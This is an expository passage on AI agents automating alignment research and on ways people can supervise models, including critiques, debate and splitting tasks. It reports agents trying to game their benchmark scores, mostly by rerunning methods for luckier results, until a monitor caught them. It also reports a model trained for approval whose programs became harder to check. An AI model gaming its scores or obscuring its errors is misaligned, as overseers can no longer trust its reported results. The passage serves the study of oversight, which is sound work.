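AI systems do much better when their ideas are judged by experiment instead of by an expert. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute for experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 13% to 77%. Each attempt by an expert also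 cost about 30 times as much. But people chose the problems and decided how to score the results, whereas choosing what to work on is a large part of the model's task in the proposal test.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used the same advantage in August 2026 to improve models' behaviour. They picked ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. Three to five existing benchmarks measured the result, using the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

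$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. With three benchmarks, a method that closes half the gap on two and none on the other scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3. The agents therefore could not succeed by improving on one benchmark alone.

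For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison is uneven, because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

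People made the important decisions before the agents started. They chose which ten failures mattered and defined each one. For example, they defined sycophancy as giving up the truth to agree with a user's stated belief, a definition that excludes empty praise for a bad poem. They selected the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. They also wrote the instructions for the judge models in some tests, decided how to combine the scores, and barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

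They also decided which side effects would disqualify a method. The agents' methods had to preserve performance on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions, but the samples were so small that a method could lose about 11 points on one of these tests and still pass. All ten winning methods scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A user might well notice that, and might not think the gains elsewhere were worth it.

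Agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts were included in the reported results. The researchers warn that agents more intent on high scores could be harder to catch, and that the approach cannot help with failures that nobody can yet measure.

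### Whether checking is easier than producing

Plans to supervise capable AI systems often rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is true of some tasks. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works.

One failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes three tests may still fail a fourth. The student programmers, who could run the code, misjudged 31% of the programs the model wrote before training and 46% of those it wrote afterward, although the model had become hardly any better at programming. Training a model to win approval can therefore make its answers harder to check.

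Producing a plausible research proposal is clearly easier than judging one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and researchers who compared them while working alone agreed barely more often than chance. Writing an excellent proposal is harder than writing a plausible one, but a researcher who can't recognise an excellent proposal wouldn't know if a model had written one.

Experts have similar trouble predicting whether a training method will work. The 28 researchers who supplied ideas had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Yet for three of the seven failures they worked on, none of their ideas both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. Reading the proposals presumably had not revealed this, but half an hour of training and a set of benchmarks did. The ideas were easy to check because someone had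 already built a way to measure success. Easy checking is also the exception to the theorem that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at most halve the need for human labels. The theorem stops applying when judging is sufficiently easier than answering.

### Helping people judge

When no such measure exists, a developer can try to make people better judges. The simplest method is discussion, which works best against misreadings and gaps in knowledge, but a persuasive colleague can also spread a mistake. The team could check for this because the original four researchers held their discussions in two separate pairs, so a mistake that spread within one pair would not have reached the other.

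A model can also write a critique for the rater to read. It's easier to check the claim that a program crashes on an empty list than to search the whole program for bugs. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that such critiques caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, although the models also invented some. Checking false alarms can use up much of the time saved. In the 2026 study of medical answers described earlier, a model that searched for evidence flagged 78% of the altered answers that rubrics had missed, but also 55% of the originals. If one answer in ten had a serious error and all the flags on the rest were mistaken, a doctor would have to examine about 57 of every 100 answers to find eight of the ten bad ones.

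In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person judges which is right. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about a passage they could not read. They chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that people also assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single model.

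The trained model in the reading task was in effect a single adviser, so an opponent might have exposed its invented statistics. This would help only if the rater could tell which side was right in the time available, and refuting a one-sentence false claim may take a page. Wen and colleagues pointed out that most tests of such aids had not used subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

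Splitting the task gives people pieces small enough to judge. To check a summary of a novel, each person could compare one chapter with its part of the summary. Experts judging business advice in *EuroExec* agreed more when they worked through specific requirements than when they ranked whole answers, which suggests that smaller questions are easier to settle. But a summary can leave out the book's theme even if its account of every chapter is accurate. Someone still has to judge how the pieces fit together, and that may be the part people originally found hard.

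A developer can compare these aids on tasks with known answers by hiding the answers from raters and counting their mistakes with and without each aid. The test should include errors from a model already trained to win human approval, since those will be harder to find than errors planted at random. It should also count how often raters change a correct verdict to a wrong one after using the aid. An aid that does well on this test may still fail on tasks without known answers, where the errors could be different.
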